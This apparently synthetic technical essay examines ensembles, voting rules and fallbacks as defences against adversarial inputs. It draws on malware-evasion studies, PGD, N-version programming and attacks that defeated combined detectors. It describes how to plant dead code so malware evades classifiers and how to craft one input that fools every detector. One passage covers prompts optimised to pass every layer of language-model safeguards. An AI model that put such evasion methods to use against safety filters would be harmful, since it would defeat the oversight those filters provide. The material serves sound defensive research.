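# Ensembles and fallback systems as defences against adversarial inputs in high-stakes classification

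## Adversarial inputs and the parts of a layered classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it may classify a file as "malicious" or "harmless", a photograph of a road sign as "stop" or "give way", or a face as one of the people in a database. Most classifiers now learn from labelled examples, and many make few mistakes on inputs that resemble those examples. They do much worse on *adversarial inputs*, which somebody has deliberately changed to make the classifier get them wrong without changing their true class.

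Engineers often combine several defences against adversarial inputs. A group of models votes, and when the vote looks doubtful, a fallback such as a hand-written rule or a human analyst takes over. *SoK* (2024), a review of attackers' knowledge, counts ensembles among the few defences with some demonstrated robustness, but judges that even the strongest current defences do not protect adequately.

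The difficulty matters most where a classification is high-stakes, which here means that a single miss does serious harm, someone gains from causing it, and that person can try again. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points to spam and malware filtering as fields where attackers with money at stake already exist and the contest with defenders is continuous. Retries greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. If one altered file in a hundred gets through and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The defender cannot simply block more files, because a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless files stops 10,000 in every million.

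### Small changes to images, large changes to files

The usual formal definition takes a classifier f, an input x with true class y, and a measure D of the distance between two inputs. An altered input x′ is adversarial if

D(x, x′) ≤ ε, the true class of x′ is still y, and f(x′) ≠ y.

The *perturbation budget* ε is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, D is commonly the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a class the attacker has chosen.

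In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and shifted its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The network then classified the panda as a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes.

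Their explanation starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. The attacker raises each value by ε if its weight is positive and lowers it by ε if its weight is negative. With n input values and weights of average magnitude m, the total shifts by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a budget of 0.007 moves the total by roughly a thousand times m. Each change is invisible, but all of them push the total in the same direction. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

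In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) attacked two Android malware classifiers. DREBIN is a linear classifier that uses the presence or absence of features in an app, and Sec-SVM is a hardened version that forces an attacker to change more features. They cut slices of working code out of harmless apps, choosing slices with features that DREBIN counts as signs of harmlessness. They then estimated how far each slice would lower a malicious app's suspicion score and planted the most effective ones until the app was classified as harmless. Each slice sat behind a condition that is always false when the app runs, so the malware behaved as before. The condition was hard for code-analysis tools to resolve, so they would not remove the slice as dead code. Excluding apps on which the research software crashed, every altered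 app evaded the classifier it targeted, even when that was Sec-SVM. Planting the code took less than 100 seconds in most cases.

One possible remedy is to build a classifier in which added features can only make an input look more suspicious. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, earlier researchers who tried this on Windows malware got many false alarms and a detection rate 13% lower on average.

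A small budget ε suits the panda image much better than the app. An attacker can give any pixel any valid colour and still have a picture. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that programs are less forgiving, since one changed byte can crash a program, and swapping a call that writes a file for one that reads it changes what the program does. The size of an edit therefore doesn't show whether the malware still works, because a tiny edit may break it while thousands of lines of idle code leave it intact. The L∞ norm is also a poor measure for features that are either present or absent, because every change has size 1. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) therefore counts the changed features and allows only additions that keep the app working.

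The number of features an attacker must change can be a misleading measure of robustness. Pierazzi and colleagues had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM, but their attack succeeded just as often. They propose instead to describe an attacker by four constraints: which transformations the attacker can make, what behaviour the altered input must preserve, which preprocessing it must survive, and whether it looks plausible to an analyst.

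The budget is not a perfect fit for images either. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable but very large in any such norm, and someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of subtly altering its image. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need an undetectable change and found no compelling case. Researchers still use the small-norm budget because it is precise enough to test. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that robustness within it does not carry over to realistic attacks, but argue that a defence which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. Experiments of this kind are therefore best used to identify defences that fail, since passing them does not prove a defence secure.

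### What the attacker knows and how he searches

A *threat model* is a description of what the attacker wants, can change and knows. An attacker with full ("white-box") access has the model and all its parameters. One with query access can submit inputs and observe the predicted class, or perhaps the class probabilities. One with neither must develop the attack on a substitute model of his own.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should be designed on the assumption that the attacker knows how it works. They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. A defence may keep a secret, but, like a key, the secret must be easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. The defence can therefore rely on keeping secret the random numbers it draws afresh for each input, but not its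 own design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) states that a convincing threat model should at least allow the attacker to know the architecture and the training algorithm, and to make queries.

An attacker may know the defence without using that knowledge. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the *static attacker*, who applies existing methods without tailoring them to any defence, from the *adaptive attacker*, who knows the defence and tailors the attack to it.

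An attacker without access to a model can still fool it through *transfer*, which occurs when an input crafted against one model also fools another. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so changing an input in a direction that harms one model often harms another. They crafted inputs against a deep network and tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both models erred, the linear classifier chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) notes that malware also transfers. Transfer is the main concern for an ensemble because a single input can fool several of its models.

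With full access, the standard search method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It uses the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse, and the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it runs as follows:

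1. Start from a random point within distance ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every input value a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If the result lies outside the budget, bring it back to the nearest allowed point, and return to step 2.

One round is x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓL)), where Π returns the result to the allowed set. The attack on the panda used a single such step.

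### Measuring robustness

*Adversarial training* uses this search as a defence. During training, the developer replaces each example with the worst version that PGD can find and trains the model to classify that version correctly. Mądry and colleagues aim to choose the parameters that minimise the average loss when the attacker maximises the loss on each input. This somewhat lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their network reached 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

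*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack belongs to the definition, as their results for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network show, all with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD against a normally trained copy, then transferred | 86.0% |
| PGD against a separate adversarially trained copy, then transferred | 64.2% |
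| One gradient step, full access | 56.1% |
| PGD with 20 steps, full access | 45.8% |

A developer who ran only the first transfer test would have concluded that attacks hardly mattered. Every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack may exist. *Certified accuracy* is a lower bound. It is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no attack within the budget can change the answer.

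Weak attacks overstate the robustness of some defences more than others. *Gradient masking* makes a model's gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial inputs. For instance, the loss may have so many spikes that PGD gets stuck on one of them. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a defence of this kind, which combines predictions from several layers of one network on noisy copies of the image. Against AutoAttack, a standard battery of automated attacks, it kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the rule for combining the predictions was masking the gradients. They replaced it with a plain average, crafted inputs against this easier version, and transferred them to the real one. This alone cut accuracy under PGD from 54.0% to 32.6%. After they averaged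 gradients over the defence's randomness and did some further tuning, the combined attacks reduced accuracy to 10.9%. The test used only 100 images, but the small sample cannot explain so large a fall.

A fixed collection of old attacks is also a poor test for a more general reason. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. A high score may then mean only that the defence recognises old attacks. Average accuracy on ordinary inputs is even less informative, because an attacker searches for failures instead of choosing inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A test on a million of them has just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

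*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence which only slows an attack from one second to ten has gained no robustness. Gilmer and colleagues allow that an imperfect malware detector may still be worth having if it relies on features that are hard to alter. The two positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of effort. A malware author can easily wait nine more seconds for a computation, but may find it much harder to rewrite the part of the program that does the damage.

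### The layered system

The systems under discussion share one layout:

input → members → combining rule → trigger → output, with a detour through the fallback when the trigger fires.

In a filter for incoming files, the *input* stage unpacks each file and extracts features from it. An attacker can target this stage directly, as Pierazzi and colleagues did when they planted code that survived a tool for stripping dead code. If all the models share the same feature extraction, a single attack on this stage affects them all.

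The individual classifiers or detectors in an *ensemble* are its *members*. An attacker looks for an input that transfers across the members, or for the weakest member if its failure is enough to defeat the ensemble. Adding members does not by itself make either search hard. Adaptive attacks defeated the combined defences that He and colleagues tested in 2017.

The *combining rule* determines how many members the attacker must fool. Suppose three members score a malicious file 0.60, 0.60 and 0.01, and each flags any file it scores above 0.5. The last column below assumes that each member wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, independently of the others.

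| Rule: block the file if | This file | The attacker must | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| the average score exceeds 0.5 | passes | pull the average down, perhaps through one member | depends on the scores |
| a majority flags it | blocked | fool two members | 0.03% |
| all members flag it (unanimity) | passes | fool any one member | 0.0001% |
| at least one member flags it ("any alarm") | blocked | fool all three | 2.97% |

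The rules that are hardest for an attacker to evade also flag the most harmless files. Members of a real ensemble are seldom independent, so in practice the differences between rules are smaller than these, both in false alarms and in attacks caught.

The *trigger* is the test that decides whether an input leaves the ensemble for the fallback. It may measure disagreement among the members, low confidence, or the output of a separate detector trained to spot adversarial inputs, and it fires when the measurement exceeds a threshold τ. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) distinguishes static attackers, who try only to evade the malware classifier, from adaptive attackers, who must also keep the detector's score at or below τ. Adaptive attackers add a penalty on that score to their objective, which makes the optimisation harder but leaves it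 a single problem. They can also send harmless files that set off the trigger until the fallback is overloaded.

Once the trigger fires, the *fallback* decides. It may be a rule, a simpler model, a person, or a safe default such as "block". An attacker can learn a rule and craft inputs that avoid it. Human reviewers have limited time, and Gilmer and colleagues note that camouflage and disguise deceive people too. A default of "block" helps an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service. If the fallback can clear a file that the ensemble would have blocked, the attacker has a reason to set off the trigger on purpose, and the layered system may be weaker than the ensemble alone.

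The *output* is the final decision and anything else the system returns. An attacker with query access can use each answer to plan his next attempt. He can tell from precise scores whether a change to the file helped, which would take more queries to learn from only "blocked" or "allowed".

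## How much combining models can raise the attacker's cost

An ensemble makes an attack harder only if an input that fools one member needs further change to fool enough of the others. For linear classifiers, this extra change is easy to calculate. It is modest and depends more on how differently the members weigh the input than on how many members there are.

### Averages and votes of linear classifiers

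Suppose member i gives an input x the score fᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ and flags it as malicious if the score is positive. Suppose also that every member gives one malicious input the same positive score m, called its *margin*. If every weight vector wᵢ has length 1, m is also the straight-line distance from that input to each member's decision boundary. The shortest perturbation that evades a single member i therefore has length m and points in the opposite direction to wᵢ.

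Now let k members average their scores, and let every pair of weight vectors have the same cosine ρ, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average is another linear classifier, with weight vector w̄ = (w₁ + … + wₖ)/k, and it also gives the input the score m. The length of w̄ follows from its dot product with itself. This contains k products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and k(k − 1) products of two different vectors, each equal to ρ:

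|w̄|² = (k + k(k − 1)ρ)/k² = (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

A perturbation of length d against w̄ lowers the average score by d·|w̄|, so flipping the decision takes

d = m/|w̄| = m·√(k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

For positive ρ, this length never exceeds m/√ρ, however many members the defender adds.

| Members k | Cosine ρ | Perturbation needed | Ceiling m/√ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.73m | none |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.22m | 1.41m |
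| 10 | 0.5 | 1.35m | 1.41m |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.04m | 1.05m |

At ρ = 0.5, going from three members to ten more than triples the computation but makes the attacker's perturbation only 10% longer. Even with weight vectors at right angles, the length grows only with the square root of k, so doubling it takes four members and multiplying it by ten takes a hundred. A negative ρ would help more, but at ρ = −1/(k − 1) the weight vectors cancel out, and no perturbation can flip the average because the average gives every input the same score. Members that perform the same task well must use many of the same differences between the classes, so ρ is normally positive.

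A majority vote of three is easier to defeat, because the attacker needs to flip only two members. The shortest perturbation that does this points against w₁ + w₂ and has length m·√(2/(1 + ρ)), which is 1.41m at ρ = 0, 1.15m at ρ = 0.5 and 1.03m at ρ = 0.9. The average is harder to defeat here only because no member's score can change faster than another's. If one score can fall sharply while the others stay the same, as in the earlier example with scores of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.01, the attacker can defeat the average through one member.

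A defender may instead accept an input as harmless only if all three members agree that it is, and send every disagreement to the fallback. To get a harmful input accepted, the attacker must then flip all three members, which requires a perturbation of size m·√(3/(1 + 2ρ)), the same as for the average. But flipping one member requires only a perturbation of size m, so an attacker who would rather face the fallback can more easily force a disagreement.

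These figures depend on equal margins. Suppose three members at right angles have margins of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Their average has a margin of 1, and flipping it takes a perturbation of length 1.73. Flipping the first member alone takes a perturbation of length 2, so adding the two weaker members makes the system easier to fool.

The gain also depends on how the budget measures distance. Suppose three members look at separate thirds of an image, and changing every pixel in a member's third by ε is just enough to flip it. Their weight vectors are at right angles, so the formula above gives a gain of 1.73. But an L∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel in the image by ε, so the budget needed to flip one member is enough to flip all three. For malware, by contrast, the budget counts changed features. Members that use separate features require separate changes, so flipping two takes twice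 as many changes as flipping one, and flipping three takes three times as many.

For a neural network, the gradient of the score takes the place of w, but its direction and length change from point to point, so the formula describes only the first small step of an attack. PGD can follow these changes towards a region where the members' gradients line up or where a margin shrinks quickly. A good attacker can therefore often succeed with a smaller perturbation than an estimate based on the cosine at the unaltered input suggests. For any two-class model, however, the average score cannot turn negative while every member's score is positive, so an averaging ensemble is never easier to fool than its weakest member, although it may be easier to fool than its best.

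### Two layers and the same input

The length of a perturbation concerns one input. The operator of a stack in which any layer can block also wants to know what share of attacks gets past all of them. If two layers judge the same inputs and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ′·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ′ is the correlation between the layers' misses, and the cosine ρ between their weight vectors does not determine it. The identity follows from writing each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The joint miss rate is then the average of the product, which equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is ρ′ times the product of the two standard deviations.

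If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the figure rises to 5.5%, so the second layer still catches almost half of the attacks that the first one misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) makes the general point that positive correlation reduces the benefit of stacking layers but does not eliminate it. In this example, however, a designer who multiplied the two miss rates would expect less than a fifth of the misses that occur.

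A small ρ′ can be misleading when the layers differ in strength. If one layer misses 10% and the other 1%, ρ′ cannot exceed 0.30. It reaches that value when the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses and so adds no protection.

Even a carefully measured ρ′ is unreliable against an attacker who optimises, because, like average accuracy, it describes only the inputs in the test. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test attacks got past both layers. If an attacker finds one such input and sends close variants of it, the joint miss rate on those variants will be near 100%, whatever the correlation was in the test.

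Alotaibi and Ahmed, who measured correlations between safeguards around a language model, also warn against estimating ρ′ by attacking each layer separately and comparing which harmful requests got through. This comparison shows whether the same requests can get past each layer, but the layers were tested on different prompts. A prompt optimised to pass a filter for improbable text will be fluent, but fluency does not help it pass a classifier that assesses meaning. Each layer may therefore fail against its own attack even if few prompts defeat both. To estimate ρ′, the tester must run the same prompts through both layers. Even that does not predict the result of an attack on the assembled system, because the attacker can then search for prompts that pass every layer at once. If one layer rewrites the prompt before the next receives it, the layers no longer classify the same input and the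 identity does not apply.

### Why separately built programs fail together

Engineers of safety-critical software faced a similar problem with *N-version programming*. Several teams write the same program from one specification, all versions run on the same input, and a voter takes the majority output. The engineers hope that the teams will make different mistakes. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand and do so independently, both fail on one in a million.

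Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two early applications in which disagreement between programs triggered a fallback. A pair of programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. On a Swedish railway, signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

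Knight and Leveson's experiment, published in 1986, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from a specification whose ambiguities an earlier experiment had helped remove, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the results with those of another program, which had already undergone several million tests.

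Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

Versions from different universities also failed on the same cases, so similar training at one university does not explain the coincidences. One Virginia version failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine version failed on all of them. Chance alone would have produced less than one shared failure. A second Virginia version shared 325 failures with the same Irvine version. In a vote among these three, at least two would have been wrong on 325 or more cases, so the vote would have done slightly worse than the best of the three alone. These three are a deliberately unfavourable example. Littlewood and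 Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, note that multi-version systems in such experiments were on average much more reliable than single versions, though far less reliable than independence would imply.

The faults show how programmers who never speak to each other can make the same mistake. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes gives the wrong answer when a computer rounds. More than one checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also qualifies. Neither mistake came from the specification. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may remove the individual mistakes and leave the common ones. Testing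 could also leave common weaknesses in an ensemble if its developer repairs each member against the same list of known attacks.

The experiment covered one application and programs of at most about a thousand lines, and Knight and Leveson do not claim that the numbers apply to other applications or larger programs. They rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, but not N-version programming itself. Some of the method's proponents attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse these critics of misdescribing it. Interest in the method has recently revived because language models can write extra versions cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This removes the old objection about cost, but it does not make the versions fail independently.

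### Difficulty that varies from input to input

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, give a mathematical reason to expect shared failures. Imagine the whole population of programmers who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose version fails on input x. If a project draws two programmers at random, the chance that both versions fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

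P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what independence would give. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, even versions written in complete isolation will fail together more often than chance. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each show tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails together with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

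Small variations in difficulty between inputs matter greatly when failures are rare. In one hypothetical population of programmers, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of the programmers' versions to fail. The average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. If the versions failed independently, a vote of five would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Because difficulty varies, it takes seventeen versions to reach that level.

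In their model, voting also makes failure more likely on some inputs. If θ(x) is 0.6, one version fails with probability 60%, a majority of three fails with probability 64.8%, and the figure approaches 100% as more versions vote. In another of their examples, a vote of seven is more reliable than any larger vote because there are some inputs on which most programmers' versions fail. Such inputs may be rare in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for them. If the versions are similarly trained classifiers instead of programs, an adversarial input that transfers well is an input with a high θ(x). On such an input, adding more classifiers from the same population makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

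*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) proposes building the versions by different methods, so that inputs that are difficult for one need not be difficult for another. If the versions have separate difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, and average failure rates Q_A and Q_B, their joint failure rate is Q_A·Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B). Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two versions can, at least in theory, fail together less often than independent ones would.

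Littlewood and Strigini apply the same equation to systems that detect intruders on a computer network. In the invented example below, attacks are an equal mix of two types, and each of three detectors misses 10% of them overall. Within each type, the detectors' misses are independent.

| Share missed by | Attack type 1 | Attack type 2 | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| B | 1% | 19% | 10% |
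| C | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| A and B together | 0.01% | 3.61% | 1.81% |
| A and C together | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Multiplying the average miss rates would give a joint miss rate of 1% for either pair. The true rate is nearly 2% for A and B, and about 0.2% for A and C. Attackers who notice that type 2 works better against A and B will stop sending type 1, which doubles that pair's joint miss rate again. Against A and C, both types work equally well. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each category of attack, and warn that the two best detectors may not form the best pair. The calculation does not cover an attacker who crafts one input to fool both A and C, because their misses on that input are no longer independent.

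Keeping the teams apart removes some common causes of failure, but it can at best aim for independent failures. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish separation from forcing the teams to use different methods and from *tailored diversity*, in which the designer chooses each layer to be strong against whatever is most likely to get past the others. Whether these approaches help depends on the attack. An attacker who must guess a separate password for each of N servers has N times the work. If all the servers share a flaw that lets him in, the extra servers add almost no work. If corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the rest, more servers give him more ways in.

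Testing can establish only modest claims about a combined system's reliability. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most one in a thousand takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, and one in ten thousand takes about 46,000. Testing each layer for a modest failure rate and multiplying the rates assumes that the layers fail independently, which is itself in question. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify this assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

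Diversity can also weaken other defences. Airbus used diverse software in several airliners, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing judged it would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against errors in the requirements.

### Why adversarial inputs transfer

Classifiers trained by different teams are in some ways less separate than the students' programs. They often learn from the same public data, and training leads each of them to use whatever patterns predict the label in that data. If a certain library is common in harmless apps and rare in malware, two malware classifiers may both learn to treat it as evidence that an app is harmless. Adding that library to a malicious app then lowers both scores, even if the classifiers have different architectures. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute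 transfer to similar weights. Shared features of this kind can explain that similarity, and in neural networks they also align the models' gradients.

*TRS* (Yang and colleagues, 2021) makes the connection between gradients and transfer precise. The theorems concern two models, F and G, and a targeted attack with a Euclidean budget ε. An input transfers if both models classify the original correctly and both assign the altered version to the attacker's chosen class. Two properties of the models set the limits on how often this can happen:

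- *Gradient similarity* is the cosine between the gradients of the two models' losses at the same input and label. S_min and S_max are its smallest and largest values over all inputs and labels.
- *Smoothness* describes how quickly a gradient changes. A model is β-smooth if moving the input by a distance r changes the gradient by at most βr. A model with β = 0 is linear in its input, and a large β allows sharp bends.

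The lower limit has the form

P(transfer) ≥ C − K·√(1 − S_min),

where C and K are positive and depend on β, the budget, the models' error rates and the attack's success against F. If the gradients are similar everywhere, the square root is close to zero and the guaranteed rate of transfer is close to C. As β grows, C falls and K rises, so for models with sharp bends similar gradients guarantee less.

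For a defender the upper limit matters more:

P(transfer) ≤ L/(ℓ − εB·(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²)

L is the sum of the two models' average losses on unaltered inputs. ℓ is the smallest loss either model has for the attacker's class on an unaltered input, so a large ℓ means that both models start far from making the mistake the attacker wants. B is the greatest length of either gradient. The limit holds only when the denominator is positive, which restricts it to small budgets.

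The attacker's best direction against both models lies halfway between their gradients, and the square root √((1 + S)/2) is the cosine of the angle between that direction and each gradient. The perturbation needed to flip two linear members has size m·√(2/(1 + ρ)), which is m divided by the same square root with ρ in place of S. The upper limit does not depend on the success rate of the attack on F, so it also applies to perturbations optimised against both models at once.

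With the invented values L = 0.2, ℓ = 5, εB = 1.5 and βε² = 1, at most 20% of inputs can transfer if the gradients are parallel, and at most 14% if they are at right angles. If βε² rises to 2, the limit for gradients at right angles rises to 46%, and the theorem gives no limit for parallel gradients. Making gradients differ therefore helps much less when the models are sharply curved.

Yang and colleagues illustrate why differing gradients alone don't protect an ensemble, using two jagged decision boundaries that run side by side. Their teeth slant differently, so the gradients are at right angles almost everywhere, yet a short step across one boundary also crosses the other. When they trained an ensemble on CIFAR-10 for differing gradients but not for smoothness, a PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 0% with a perturbation budget of only 0.01.

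The limits are more useful as a guide to what a developer should change than as a guarantee for a particular system. S_max is the largest gradient similarity over all possible inputs, but a developer can measure similarity only at the inputs they test. An attacker can choose an untested input, where the gradients may be almost parallel.

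## Attacks that target the whole ensemble

An attacker with full access can write the whole ensemble, including its combining rule and detectors, as a single function of the input and search for an input that defeats it. The attacker therefore does not have to craft an input against one member and hope that it also fools the others.

### One objective for the whole system

PGD fixes a budget and looks for the worst error within it. Another standard method, by Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Extended to several members and detectors, it minimises

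‖x′ − x‖² + c·(Σᵢ J(fᵢ(x′), t) + Σⱼ max(0, Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ)).

The first term is the squared length of the perturbation. J(fᵢ(x′), t) is a penalty that shrinks as the output of member i moves towards t, the attacker's target class. Dⱼ(x′) is the suspicion score of detector j, which adds nothing once it is below the threshold τⱼ. The constant c sets how much weight the attacker gives to succeeding relative to keeping the perturbation small.

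The first sum needs to cover only the members whose votes the attacker needs. If three members decide by majority vote, the attacker can leave out the one that is hardest to fool. The attacker should also choose a J that drops to zero once a member is fooled. Otherwise the search may keep targeting a member that is already fooled while another is not.

If the system adds random noise to each input, the gradient from a single run partly reflects that run's noise. The attacker therefore runs the system many times on the same input, with fresh noise each time, and averages the gradients. Researchers call this *expectation over transformation* (EOT).

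Some steps in a system give the attacker no useful gradient. If a system rounds every pixel to one of eight levels, a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker instead computes gradients on a copy of the system that omits the rounding or replaces it with a smooth step, then tests each candidate input on the real system. The copy's gradients only need to be accurate enough to guide the search.

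### Three combined defences from 2017

He et al. used attacks of this kind on three combined defences. In small experiments, they drew 100 test images each from the MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 datasets and discarded those the classifier already got wrong. They measured distortion as the Euclidean length of the perturbation, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

*Feature squeezing*, by Xu and colleagues, compares an image with two coarser copies of itself. One copy has fewer colour levels, which removes small changes to many pixels. The other has each pixel replaced by the median of the surrounding pixels, which removes large changes to a few. The same classifier processes all three versions, and the system rejects the image if any two sets of class probabilities differ by more than a threshold. Xu and colleagues reported 99.74% accuracy against static attackers on a test set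 that was half adversarial.

To beat this system, an attacker needs an image that the classifier gets wrong in the same way in all three versions. The attack by He and colleagues followed gradients through only the original and the smoothed copy, because colour reduction blocks the gradient, but used all three versions to check whether the detector would fire. It succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's outputs for the three versions agreed slightly more closely, on average, for adversarial images than for unaltered ones.

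The table gives the mean distortions for all three defences. The two CIFAR-10 tests used different networks, so their baselines differ.

| Defence | Dataset | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

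The second row looks odd because beating the combined system took less distortion than beating colour reduction alone. An image that gets past the combined system must produce nearly the same output in all three versions, so it almost always fools the reduced-colour version too. The smallest distortion that beats colour reduction alone can therefore hardly be more than 0.601, and the search that arrived at 0.945 probably missed it. Measured distortion, like robust accuracy, depends on the attack. When He and colleagues tried a different attack on the strongest colour reduction for MNIST, it also succeeded on every image, but with a mean distortion of 7.49 instead of 3.86.

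The second defence, *specialists+1* by Abbasi and Gagné, uses an ensemble of classifiers trained on different sets of classes. For each class, Abbasi and Gagné identified the classes it is most often mistaken for under attack, then trained one specialist on that group and another on the remaining classes. For ten digits, the ensemble has 20 specialists and one generalist trained on all ten. If the generalist and every specialist trained on a class choose that class, the system outputs it. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, and the operator can reject images on which the vote is split.

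He and colleagues picked a random wrong digit for each image and added up the losses of every classifier able to output that digit. All of those classifiers then agreed on the wrong digit for every image. They reported a distortion 81% higher than for a single MNIST classifier, but this comparison probably overstates the ensemble's robustness. The 81% figure matches the baseline of 1.38, which appears to come from an untargeted attack, and reaching a randomly chosen digit is harder than reaching any wrong digit. When the random digit was one that attacks commonly confuse with the true digit, the mean distortion was only 1.86.

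The third defence combines three detectors that were not designed to be used together. Gong and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. Metzen and colleagues trained a similar classifier on values from the network's inner layers. Feinman and colleagues measured how typical the values in the last hidden layer are. The combined system rejects an image if any of the three detectors flags it.

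He and colleagues built the detectors into the classifier as an extra class, "adversarial", with this score:

(1 + the highest detector score) × the highest score of any ordinary class.

A detector fires when its score is above zero, and the extra class then scores higher than all the others. An ordinary targeted attack that makes the enlarged classifier choose any other class therefore also evades all three detectors.

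They also crafted images against one detector at a time and tested them on the other two:

| Crafted against | Also fools Gong | Also fools Metzen | Also fools Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

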